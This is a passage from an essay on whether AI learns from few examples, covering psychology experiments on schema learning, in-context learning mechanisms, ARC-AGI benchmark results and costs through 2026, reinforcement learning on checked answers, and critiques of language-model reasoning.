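Students read about four friends who each want something that costs $240 but can spare only $60 every three months. The friends draw lots for their turns. Every three months they pool their money, and one of them takes the $240 to spend. The story includes many irrelevant details, such as brands and shops. Savings clubs like this are common in some countries, so the researchers discarded the answers of students who already knew the scheme. They listed in advance what the scheme requires, such as equal contributions, and what can vary, such as the number of members.

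Eleven students wrote a general description of the scheme. On average they included 84 per cent of the requirements, and they generalised or left out 88 per cent of the details that can vary. In another experiment, students who had read only the story answered 83 per cent of questions about the general scheme correctly, compared with 81 per cent for students who had read an abstract description of it. Most of the mistakes were sensible. For example, one student denied that there must be as many meetings as members, because the group could collect money every week and pay one person at the end of the month.

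Another group came back a day later, not expecting a test. They answered 84 per cent of the general questions correctly but only 60 per cent of the questions about the story's details, where guessing would give about 50. They had probably formed the general rule while reading, since they no longer remembered enough of the story to work the rule out afterwards.

These were small groups of students who all knew about money, shopping and trust. In *Similarity-Based and Explanation-Based Learning of Explanatory and Nonexplanatory Information*, Ahn and Brewer studied what happens when people lack the relevant knowledge. They used the potlatch, a ceremony of the peoples of north-western North America in which a chief gives away valuables to raise his status. Fifty-two students read about one potlatch without being told its purpose and answered 16 yes-or-no questions. Each then read one of four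 further passages and answered the questions again.

| Further passage | Correct answers on what the purpose explains | Correct answers on arbitrary details that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Another potlatch with the same details | 49% before, 50% after | 29% before, 27% after |
| Another potlatch with different details | 46% before, 51% after | 29% before, 81% after |
| Another potlatch with different details, plus background knowledge | 54% before, 79% after | 33% before, 58% after |
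| A general account, plus background knowledge | 51% before, 82% after | 13% before, 39% after |

Background knowledge helped students understand what the potlatch ceremony was for, but a second example barely helped. A second example could, however, teach arbitrary details that no explanation could show, such as that guests may use any gate, if it described a potlatch where they used a different one. Ahn and Brewer had also expected the second potlatch to teach students which arbitrary customs were compulsory, such as the host looking at the guests before the dancing, but it did not.

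Ahn, Brewer and Mooney published a fuller study, *Schema acquisition from a single example*, in 1992. According to the summary in the University of Texas at Austin's *Publications* list, people in the first experiment learned significantly by explanation only when they actively used the background information they had just learned. Experiments in *Explanation and prior knowledge interact to guide learning* suggest that asking people to explain what they see prompts them to use what they already know. People who explained found patterns that fitted their prior knowledge, but were no more likely than others to find several patterns. The effect was weaker when they believed their knowledge was irrelevant to the task.

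Bower's answer therefore holds for things a person can explain. It does not hold for weddings and birthday parties, which, as Ahn and colleagues point out, partly follow conventions that can't be explained. It can also fail for very abstract ideas. In an experiment they cite, people who read about a general capturing a fortress by attacking from all sides at once did not grasp the broader idea of making several weak forces converge until they read a second, analogous story. Learning a first language takes years and tens of millions of words. When people can't rule out the alternatives from what they already know, they need examples to rule them out, as a network does.

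Explanations can make examples more useful to networks too. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2022), Lampinen, Roy and colleagues trained simulated agents to pick the odd one out of four objects. In a three-dimensional room, agents that received only a reward for the right choice stayed near chance. Agents that also had to predict an explanation, for instance that the object was the only large one, chose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time.

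In another experiment the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. When the explanations mentioned only shape, the agents chose by shape in over 85 per cent of later tests that separated the three features. But the researchers' software wrote the explanations. Unlike the students in the savings club example, the agents did not derive them from anything they knew.

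### What counts as an example

In the giraffe comparison, Russell counts one picture for the child and the whole training set for the network. A consistent count would also include whatever prepared the child to learn from that picture, which could mean evolution, years of seeing and touching things, and schooling.

Pinker raised evolution in the podcast. He mentioned Noam Chomsky's proposal of an innate universal grammar, and the psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke's idea that children start with concepts of physical objects and of agents with beliefs and desires. Russell thought some of this was probably innate, but that prior knowledge would matter just as much if none of it were.

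Evolution drew on an enormous number of lives, but it could pass on only what fits in the genome. That is about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. The weights of the largest Llama 2 model take up about 140 gigabytes. Evolution is therefore more like engineers choosing a network design and training method than like pretraining. A good design can greatly reduce the data a learner needs, but if we count evolution's failures among a child's examples, we should also count decades of failed designs among a network's examples.

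Counting sensory input could change the totals completely. Suppose, as a round figure for illustration, that a child's eyes deliver one megabyte a second for 12 hours a day. By the age of ten the child has received about 158 terabytes, slightly more than Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens at four bytes each. Most of it is repetitive, though, since one second of a living room looks much like the next. Children who are born blind also learn to talk, so sight cannot be the main reason why children need so few words.

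Pictures have not helped small language models so far either. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes a contest that added a collection of text and images, but no entry in the picture track beat the organisers' own models that year or the next. The methods may have been poor. Years of looking at things surely do matter for recognising a giraffe in a cartoon.

Schooling makes it hard to say whose examples to count. A student who learns the law of gravitation in an afternoon benefits from centuries of other people's observations. Russell told Pinker that even vocabulary helps in this way, because someone who has the concept of doing a PhD can plan a career in physics much more easily. Language models learn from the same textbooks and vocabulary, so a fair comparison with people would count this inheritance for both or for neither.

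Whether to count pretraining examples depends on the purpose. Russell's 2022 definition of general-purpose AI is about learning new tasks quickly, so pretraining should count as prior knowledge, as childhood does for a person, and only later examples should count towards the new task. The task must be new, though, because a model pretrained on thousands of similar cases has not learned it from the two examples in its prompt. The claim that the world holds too few examples is about where knowledge originally comes from, so an assessment of it must include all the pretraining examples.

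The two counts can differ greatly. In 2025, researchers improved a language model's mathematics by reinforcement learning on a single problem. One example was enough only because the model had already learned a great deal of mathematics from its pretraining text.

### What pretraining did to Russell's claim

In 2020 Russell called prior knowledge "completely absent" in deep learning systems. This was a fair description of a network that starts from random weights, but it does not fit a pretrained language model, which can explain why an animal's neck may help to identify its species but its owner's identity does not. Russell conceded that a network's accumulated features might simplify the next concept, and this turned out to matter much more than he suggested. Whether a model uses such knowledge when it learns something new is a separate question, as it was for the students in the 1992 study.

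Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models trained on 100 million words did not reliably learn from examples in a prompt. They cite evidence that this ability depends on induction heads, small parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Induction heads appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than 20 times the number of words a child hears by the age of 12. Choshen and colleagues still listed the problem as open in 2026.

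A network can therefore acquire prior knowledge that gives it some ability to learn quickly, but with current methods it needs far more text than a person does. Developers have already found that much text on everyday subjects. Progress is harder in a field with only a few million words written about it, and depends on how much of what a model learned from other subjects applies there.

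## Learning new rules from examples in the prompt

Pretraining takes trillions of tokens, but a pretrained model can then learn some tasks from two or three examples in its prompt. This in-context learning is the main counterexample to Russell's claim that networks need huge numbers of examples. It counts against the claim only if the model had not already learned the task in pretraining, and it is hard to find a task that is missing from training data that includes much of the web.

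### Few-shot prompts in GPT-3

In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described the language model GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as the company's previous model. They gave it a short description of a task, some solved examples and a new case to complete. It usually did better with more examples, and the examples helped larger models more.

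In one task, GPT-3 had to recover a word that had random punctuation marks and spaces inserted between its letters. It got 8 per cent right from the description alone, 45 per cent with one example and 67 per cent with many. It almost never spelled a reversed word forwards, however many examples it saw. GPT-3 could also use an invented word in a sensible sentence after reading its definition. This is closer to what Gordon Bower meant when he said that people need one example.

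Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned these tasks from the prompt or recognised them from its training data. Recognition is the obvious explanation for translation into French, but less obviously so for removing random punctuation, which few people have had reason to write about.

### How a fixed network can learn from a prompt

The weights stay the same during in-context learning, but attention lets the network use everything earlier in the text, so the examples can change how it treats the next case. Researchers have proposed several accounts of how this works, and the accounts make different predictions about new tasks.

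The simplest way for a model to use examples in its prompt is to copy from them. Induction heads copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported that these heads form at the point in training when models suddenly get better at using earlier text. In small models, removing the heads removed much of this ability. For large models, the evidence was only that the heads and the ability appeared together. Some of the heads also matched words by kind, such as months or animals, which makes copying more like nearest-neighbour matching. A network that worked only in this way would handle a new case only if it resembled one of the examples in the respects that matter for the task.

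On another account, proposed by Sang Michael Xie and colleagues in 2021, pretraining teaches the network a great many tasks, and the prompt is evidence about which of them it now faces:

p(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

Suppose the prompt contains the example "4 → 8" and the network has learned two tasks that fit, doubling and adding four. If doubling was three times as common in pretraining, the network should give it a weight of 75 per cent. A second example, "5 → 10", rules out adding four and raises the weight on doubling to 100 per cent. Two examples are enough because the network's hypothesis space is tiny, but no number of examples would help with a task outside that space.

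Sewon Min and colleagues found support for this account in 2022. When they replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones, many models did almost as well as before. The examples apparently served to identify the task, which the models could already do. A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues swapped the labels consistently, so that favourable reviews were labelled "negative". Small models kept to the usual meanings, but large ones followed the swapped labels. Large models therefore take some of the rule from the prompt, although swapping two labels is about as simple as a new rule can be.

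The remaining account is that the network trains a small model of its own while it reads. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that a simplified attention layer can do exactly what one step of gradient descent does. Suppose the rule to learn is y = wx, with w starting at 0, and the examples are x = 1, y = 3 and x = 2, y = 6. One step of size 0.2 on half the squared error gives:

w = 0.2 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 3

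For a new x of 4, the prediction is 12. Attention can get the same result without ever computing w. It multiplies the new x by each old x to see how well they match, which gives 4 and 8, then uses these numbers to weight the old answers:

0.2 × (4 × 3 + 8 × 6) = 12

Shivam Garg and colleagues trained transformers on prompts made from random linear functions. The transformers then learned functions they had not seen before from examples in the prompt, almost as well as least squares, the standard statistical method. But both the transformers and least squares need about 20 examples to determine a linear function with 20 unknown coefficients. These results suggest that a network can learn a new rule of a familiar type from about as many examples as ordinary statistical methods need, but gets no benefit from understanding why an example is as it is.

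A 2023 experiment by Allan Raventós and colleagues suggests that recognising a familiar rule and learning a new one are two ends of a scale. They pretrained transformers on different numbers of linear functions. Transformers trained on few functions treated every prompt as one of those functions, but those trained on many thousands began to solve functions that were not in their training data. Variety in pretraining may therefore matter more than the number of examples, and web text is extremely varied. However, most of this evidence comes from small transformers trained on artificial problems, and large language models may do something messier.

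All these accounts describe a single pass. A model that uses chain of thought can also write down a guess at the rule, check it against the examples and try another. We can't tell how well that will work from the limits on what attention does with the examples by itself.

### Explanations added to the examples

A person can turn one case into a rule by explaining it. *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* (2022), by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind, tested whether explanations also help language models. For each of 40 difficult tasks, they put five solved examples in a prompt and added a sentence or two after each answer explaining why it was right.

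The explanations helped the largest model, which had 280 billion weights, but not the small ones. The gain was modest unless the researchers first used a few extra questions to choose the best explanations. They also tried prompts that contained explanations with their words scrambled, explanations from other examples, or true statements that explained nothing. Real explanations worked better than any of these, so the benefit came from the connection between an example and its explanation, not just from the extra text.

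People wrote the explanations, so the experiment is evidence that a large model can use an explanation, but not that it can build one.

### A language from one grammar book

Russell complained to Pinker in 2020 that deep learning systems cannot read a book and use what they learned. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested almost exactly this in 2023. They used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text on the web. The linguist Eline Visser had written a grammar of Kalamang that was more than 500 pages long. The researchers gave language models a word list, about 400 translated sentences and material from the grammar, and asked them to translate new sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of letters it shared with the correct one.

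| Learner | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model of 2023 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| A person who studied the same materials | 51.6 | 57.0 |

The person did better, especially when translating into Kalamang, but the models' scores were still respectable. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take the whole book in one prompt, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person had. The model appeared to have learned a language from an explanation of its rules.

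Seth Aycock and colleagues then tested which parts of the book helped. A grammar contains explanations, such as where the verb goes, and hundreds of example sentences with translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), they gave models either the explanations or the example sentences. Almost all the improvement came from the example sentences. The explanations alone helped very little, and the results were much the same for Nepali and Guarani. An ordinary translation network fine-tuned on the example sentences also matched the performance of a language model given the whole book.

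This seriously weakens the claim that the models had learned from the book's rules, but it doesn't show that they can't use a rule. The example sentences also supply vocabulary, and a score based on shared letters rewards the right words even in the wrong order. Written grammar did help with tasks that depend directly on grammar, such as judging whether a sentence is well formed. A person with only the explanations and a word list might not translate well either.

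In 2025, Chen Zhang and colleagues used Zhuang, a language of southern China, to test separately whether models could find the relevant rule in a grammar book and whether they could apply it. Much of the difficulty was in finding the rule. When given the right rule, the models could apply it if it was simple but had trouble if it was complicated. Writing the rules as small programs improved both steps, which fits Russell's view that programs are a good language for general knowledge. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Current models are much better at reasoning from written instructions, so the 2024 results are a poor guide to what they would do with Visser's grammar.

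### Chollet's measure of intelligence

François Chollet, whom Russell quotes on program-like models, wanted a test that a system could not pass by having read enough. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns what it knows and experiences into skill at new tasks. Leaving out some weights and the technical way of measuring each quantity, his formula is:

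intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Under this definition, a lot of knowledge or practice counts against a system, because the system then needs less intelligence to reach the same skill. A chess program that has played 50 million games against itself may be stronger than a child who has played 50, yet less intelligent. Chollet's definition, like Russell's from 2022, makes sample efficiency part of intelligence. Nobody can calculate his formula for a real person or network, so he also designed a set of puzzles on which people and machines would start with roughly the same relevant knowledge.

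Each puzzle in the resulting benchmark, now called ARC-AGI, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. As Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe the format, there are usually about three pairs. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right, with two attempts. The grids have up to 30 rows and columns and ten colours, which the data files represent by the digits 0 to 9. Here is a very small puzzle of this kind, where 0 is black and 2 is red:

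```
Example 1            Example 2            New grid

3 0 0      2 0 0     0 0 4      0 0 2     0 0 8 0 0
3 0 3  ->  2 0 3     4 0 4  ->  4 0 2     0 0 8 0 8  ->  ?
3 0 3      2 0 3     4 0 4      4 0 2     8 0 8 0 8
```

After the first example, the rule could be that the left-hand bar turns red. The second example rules this out, and it uses a different colour, so the rule isn't about green bars either. The natural answer is that the tallest bar turns red, so the middle bar of the new grid should turn red. A solver needs to know what an object is and how to compare heights, but doesn't need any facts about the world. Chollet calls such basic notions core knowledge, and children have them by about the age of four.

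### From still puzzles to games

Chollet published the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules or apply them in sequence. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that a person takes about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. The first level of a game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. To keep the games different, the designers took it as a sign that two games were too similar if one program could solve both and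 was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people who were seeing the game for the first time:

level score = (human actions ÷ player's actions)²

If people take 10 actions to complete a level, a system that takes 20 scores 25 per cent for that level, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Using fewer actions than people earns a small, capped bonus, and later levels count for more. Only actions in the game are counted, so the system can think for any length of time between them.

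The human baseline for ARC-AGI-1 comes from two people, who scored 97 and 98 per cent on its hidden puzzles. For the later versions, the foundation says people can solve 100 per cent, by which it means that at least two people solved each task. Ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-3 game, so a game could be included even if eight of them failed. The human action counts also come only from people who completed the level. A system that scores 100 per cent therefore does better than a typical person would on the whole set.

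### Scores and costs up to December 2026

The table's figures come from Chollet and colleagues, the foundation's paper on the third version, and two later reports: ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The o3 and GPT-5.2 rows give the foundation's own measurements from the time. The scores come from several test sets, so small differences between scores mean little.

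| Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ARC-AGI-1** | | | |
| 2020 | Competition winner, searching through programs | About 20% | Not given |
| 2024 | Competition's best, with test-time training | 53.5% | Not given |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, early version | 88% | About $4,500 a puzzle |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | About $12 a puzzle |
| **ARC-AGI-2** | | | |
| November 2025 | Competition winner | 24% | $0.20 a puzzle |
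| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 a puzzle |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software from Poetiq | 54% | $31 a puzzle |
| December 2026 | Competition winner | 91.25% | Not given |
| **ARC-AGI-3** | | | |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not given |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its notes | 62.7% | $26,098 in all |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its reasoning | 99.9% | $18,817 in all |
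| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard test | 81.2% | Not given |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, keeping its reasoning | 100% | Not given |

Language models without chain of thought had still not done well on the first version by 2026, according to the foundation. The first language models to do well were those that reason in writing before they answer. This fits the theory of circuits in loops, since a puzzle may need more steps than one pass through the model allows.

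AI performance on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply in less than six months. In March the best of the four leading models scored half of one per cent, and the foundation described the benchmark as the only one of its kind that AI had not yet mastered. By September GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize found that it turned an unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning. A deep network was thus writing down explicit knowledge about a new game, of the kind Russell wants AI systems to have, and using it to choose actions.

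### Training on similar puzzles

A score on ARC-AGI measures learning only if the system hasn't practised on near copies of the puzzles. The foundation believes the leading models had practised this way for at least the first two versions. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained digits and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours, but the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code. *ARC-AGI-3* also describes how a developer could create such practice on a large scale by having a model invent new puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then training it on the reasoning that worked. Millions of these puzzles might cover the possible rules so densely that the model would have little left to learn during the test.

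In Chollet's formula, this kind of practice increases the denominator, so a given score represents less intelligence. The high scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are therefore weak evidence about learning from three examples. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* attributes the scores largely to laboratories working towards a target, and describes the resulting systems as specialised reasoning machines.

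ARC-AGI-3 is better protected. The foundation released 25 games and kept 110 hidden, and it made the hidden ones harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. Preparation for some games also seems to transfer badly to others. Researchers at Duke University used three public games to build software around a model (a "harness"). The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of another game, but on yet another game the model scored 0 with or without it.

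A developer can still train a model on thousands of invented games, and outsiders can't check whether it has. But the hidden games have different rules, so this training would help only if it produced a general skill at working out unfamiliar games. The people tested also have that skill, from years of playing, so it would be odd to disqualify a model for learning it. We can't conclude, though, that the skill extends to fields where nobody can generate practice tasks and check the answers by machine.

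Chollet's Deep Learning with Python makes a more general version of this objection, stating that a language model is helpless when a problem has no direct equivalent in its training data, however simple the problem is. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues made the more moderate claim that AI reasoning works where the model knows enough about the subject and can check its answers, whereas human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in this way. The first claim is hard to reconcile with near-perfect scores on hidden games chosen for their novelty. The second is partly right but overstates the difference from people, since the students who read about the potlatch could not work out its purpose either until somebody gave them the background knowledge.

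### Search and cost

A solver can also pass by trying huge numbers of rules until one fits the examples. The 2020 winner did this by combining hand-written operations. The method still works to some extent. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report a program with no neural network that solves 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each.

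Search is a good way to learn a rule from few examples if the solver prefers simple rules. But this is induction, and it doesn't explain why the rule holds. In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a solver can test any number of guesses against the examples without penalty. In ARC-AGI-3, every experiment uses up an action, and the designers rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts. A system that uses fewer actions than most people therefore cannot be trying moves blindly, but it may well be trying thousands of ideas in its reasoning, which the score doesn't count.

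This hidden effort adds to the cost. Across the 55 games in the September results, GPT-6 Astra cost about $475 a game with its notes and $340 with its reasoning kept. The foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or roughly $20 a game. The model needed as little experience of the games as people did, but cost about twenty times as much. More thinking per move made it cheaper, because it finished in fewer moves. At medium effort with notes, it cost $48,090, or about $874 a game, and scored 38.6 per cent.

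Russell's argument is about the number of examples, and the amount of computation mostly doesn't matter to it, so expense is a weak objection here. The objection is also temporary, since the cost of a similar score on ARC-AGI-1 fell by a factor of almost 400 between o3 and GPT-5.2, largely because the newer model made fewer parallel attempts. Competition entries have to run offline on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard with twelve hours on four graphics chips.

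Training a neural network does not always take thousands of examples. CompressARC, which Chollet and colleagues describe, has only 76,000 weights and no pretraining. It starts from random weights for every puzzle, trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone, and solves 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, mostly the easy ones. For each puzzle it solves, gradient descent finds the rule from about three examples. In place of pretraining, its designers built in assumptions about grids and a strong preference for short descriptions.

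### What the model keeps

A person who has worked out a game remembers it the next day, but playing a game doesn't change a language model's weights. Whatever the model learned is in its context, the text it can currently read.

A model can lose part of what it has learned even during the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled, with no change to the model, when the company let it keep its earlier reasoning from move to move and compress that reasoning when it grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had solved any level after the first under the official conditions. The newest models also score higher when they keep their reasoning. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3 per cent in the standard test, where it chooses which notes to keep,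 and 100 per cent when it keeps its reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon goes from 49.8 to 97.5 per cent.

These gaps suggest that early low scores partly measured memory rather than learning. They also raise doubts about what the reasoning contained. Someone who fully understands a small game can write down its rules briefly, and those notes should be enough to play it. A model that does much worse with only its own notes either writes poor ones or relies on half-formed ideas and records of past moves that it has not turned into a rule. Frieder's system addresses this by making the model keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games.

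After the game ends, even good notes help only if somebody saves them and puts them into a later prompt. In-context learning therefore answers the complaint that networks learn slowly, but it doesn't explain how a system could keep building knowledge for years.

### Relevant and irrelevant features

A learner can answer correctly either by finding the rule or by relying on resemblance to earlier examples. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) presents a test to tell these apart, which varies the feature that determines the label separately from the one that doesn't. In the paper's illustration, green objects are "daxes" and purple ones are "feps", whatever their shape.

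| Training examples | New case | Learner with the rule | Learner that goes by resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green diamond is a dax; purple diamond is a fep | Green circle | Dax | Dax |
| The same two, and purple circle is a fep | Green circle | Dax | Undecided |

The extra example should help a learner that looks for a rule, because it confirms that shape doesn't matter. But it confuses a learner that relies on resemblance, because the green circle now looks like a dax in colour and a fep in shape. The difference in accuracy between the first and second rows measures how much a learner relies on resemblance. In a simple version with points on a plane, ordinary neural networks fell between relying purely on rules and relying purely on resemblance, and larger networks relied more on resemblance. Those networks had no pretraining and learned by changing their weights.

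Stephanie Chan and colleagues applied the idea to prompts later in 2022. Transformers trained on artificial images and labels generalised from examples in the prompt mostly by resemblance, whereas those pretrained on ordinary language mostly followed rules, and the larger ones did so more. This is the clearest sign that pretraining changes how a network learns as well as the information it stores, although the rules concerned only a single feature.

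ARC-AGI meets the same standard only in part. The features that matter change from puzzle to puzzle, so a system with a fixed preference for one feature, such as colour, would fail most of them. The system also has to produce a whole grid, which makes lucky guesses very unlikely. But the designers don't vary the features systematically within a puzzle. In the puzzle with the bars, a solver that had learned "the bar that touches the top turns red" would give the right answer, because the tallest bar also touches the top. Only a further grid in which no bar reached the top would expose the mistake. The levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game are better at exposing wrong rules, because each level puts the same objects in a new arrangement and a solver with a wrong rule will usually need extra actions.

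No version of ARC-AGI supplies a theory from which to explain an example. The grammar-book experiments do, but they never vary the relevant rules and the irrelevant details separately. The foundation could fairly easily design a test that does both. It would give the model the written rules of a hidden game and one solved level, then change a rule while keeping the game's appearance the same. A model that explained the solved level from the written rules should need hardly any extra actions after the change, as long as it was told the new rule. A model that relied on resemblance to the solved level would keep making the old moves.

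## Solving problems that have no similar solved cases

The rules of an ARC-AGI game are new to the player, but the designers know them and know that people can win. Pinker's objection in 2020 was about problems that nobody has solved. He argued that nobody can train an AI on 60 million other diseases and their cures. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he made the same point about global warming and peace in the Middle East.

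This is a fair objection to supervised learning, which is what Pinker had in mind. But since 2024, AI companies have trained their strongest language models partly by a method that needs problems and a way to check the answers, but no worked solutions.

### Learning from checked answers

A reasoning model is a language model whose developers have trained it to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek explained how it had trained its own, R1. Both companies used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, gets a reward that depends on the result, and becomes more likely to do whatever earned the reward. DeepSeek's version has four steps:

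1. The model writes several solutions to one problem. They differ because it picks each word partly at random.
2. A program checks each final answer, or runs the code that the model wrote, and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. Training changes the weights to make the words of the better attempts more likely and those of the worse attempts less likely.

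How strongly an attempt affects the weights depends on its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, no attempt is better than the others and the model learns nothing. The practice problems therefore have to be ones that the model already solves now and then, so a developer can't just have a model practise on curing cancer.

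DeepSeek trained one version of R1 with no worked solutions at this stage. The model's score on a hard American school competition still rose from 16 per cent to over 70 per cent. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck its own steps.

For proofs, the developers don't even need to know the answer. They can use Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a 2024 system for olympiad mathematics, trained by trying to prove or disprove about 80 million Lean statements, with Lean checking each attempt. A language model had produced the statements by translating about a million problems written in ordinary language. Eighty million is more than Pinker's 60 million, but questions are much easier to produce without answers than with them.

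It is less clear how much of the ability comes from this training. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that when models had hundreds of attempts at each problem, the original models could solve at least as many problems as the versions trained by reinforcement learning. In those models, the training seemed mostly to increase the frequency of good solutions that pretraining had already made possible.

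### Spending more computation on one problem

A reasoning model can write a few lines about an easy problem and many thousands about a hard one, and the written steps let it do computations that don't fit in one pass through the network. It can also make many separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model solves a problem in one of every thousand attempts on average, 5,000 attempts will include a right answer 99.3 per cent of the time. This helps only if something can pick out the right answer. Lean can do this for proofs, so a model can be useful in mathematics even if nearly all its attempts are wrong.

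On the hardest olympiad problems, AlphaProof generated a huge number of variations of the problem, trained on them, and used what it learned to work on the original. It needed similar cases, but it made them itself, and nobody had to solve them first.

### Kiwis and towers

Two studies from Apple are the best-known evidence that language models do not really reason. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 school word problems from a popular test into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most of the models tested did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals, which suggests that they had partly memorised the test.

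The researchers then added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points; GPT-4o lost 32 points and o1-preview about 17. Putting eight solved versions of the same problem, without the extra clause, in the prompt hardly helped.

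Explanation should prevent this mistake. A learner that had worked out why the total is 190 would ignore the size of the kiwis, just as it ignored the colour of the box. A good pupil wouldn't subtract the small kiwis either, though they might wonder why the problem mentions them. The test is a little unfair, since school problems rarely include irrelevant facts.

Parshin Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) on four puzzles of adjustable length. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The models did well on short versions, but their accuracy fell to zero by about ten discs. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the method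 in the prompt made little difference.

The study's scoring made part of this collapse almost inevitable, because one wrong move spoils the whole answer:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect answer if 99% of moves are right | If 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Practically none | Practically none |

A solver that understood the puzzle perfectly but slipped once in a hundred moves would also seem to collapse between five and ten discs.

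Alex Lawsen raised other objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written partly by Claude. A full list of moves for 15 discs exceeds the models' output limit. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the models got a zero for failing to solve them. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one. These objections are right but don't explain all the failures. The list of 1,023 moves for 10 discs fits within the limit, and the models also failed on river crossings that take only 11 moves.

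Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. They divided the work into single moves, gave a small language model the method and took repeated votes on each move. The length of the puzzle was therefore not the obstacle. However, the result shows that the system could follow a known method reliably but doesn't show that it could find one.

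### The Riemann hypothesis

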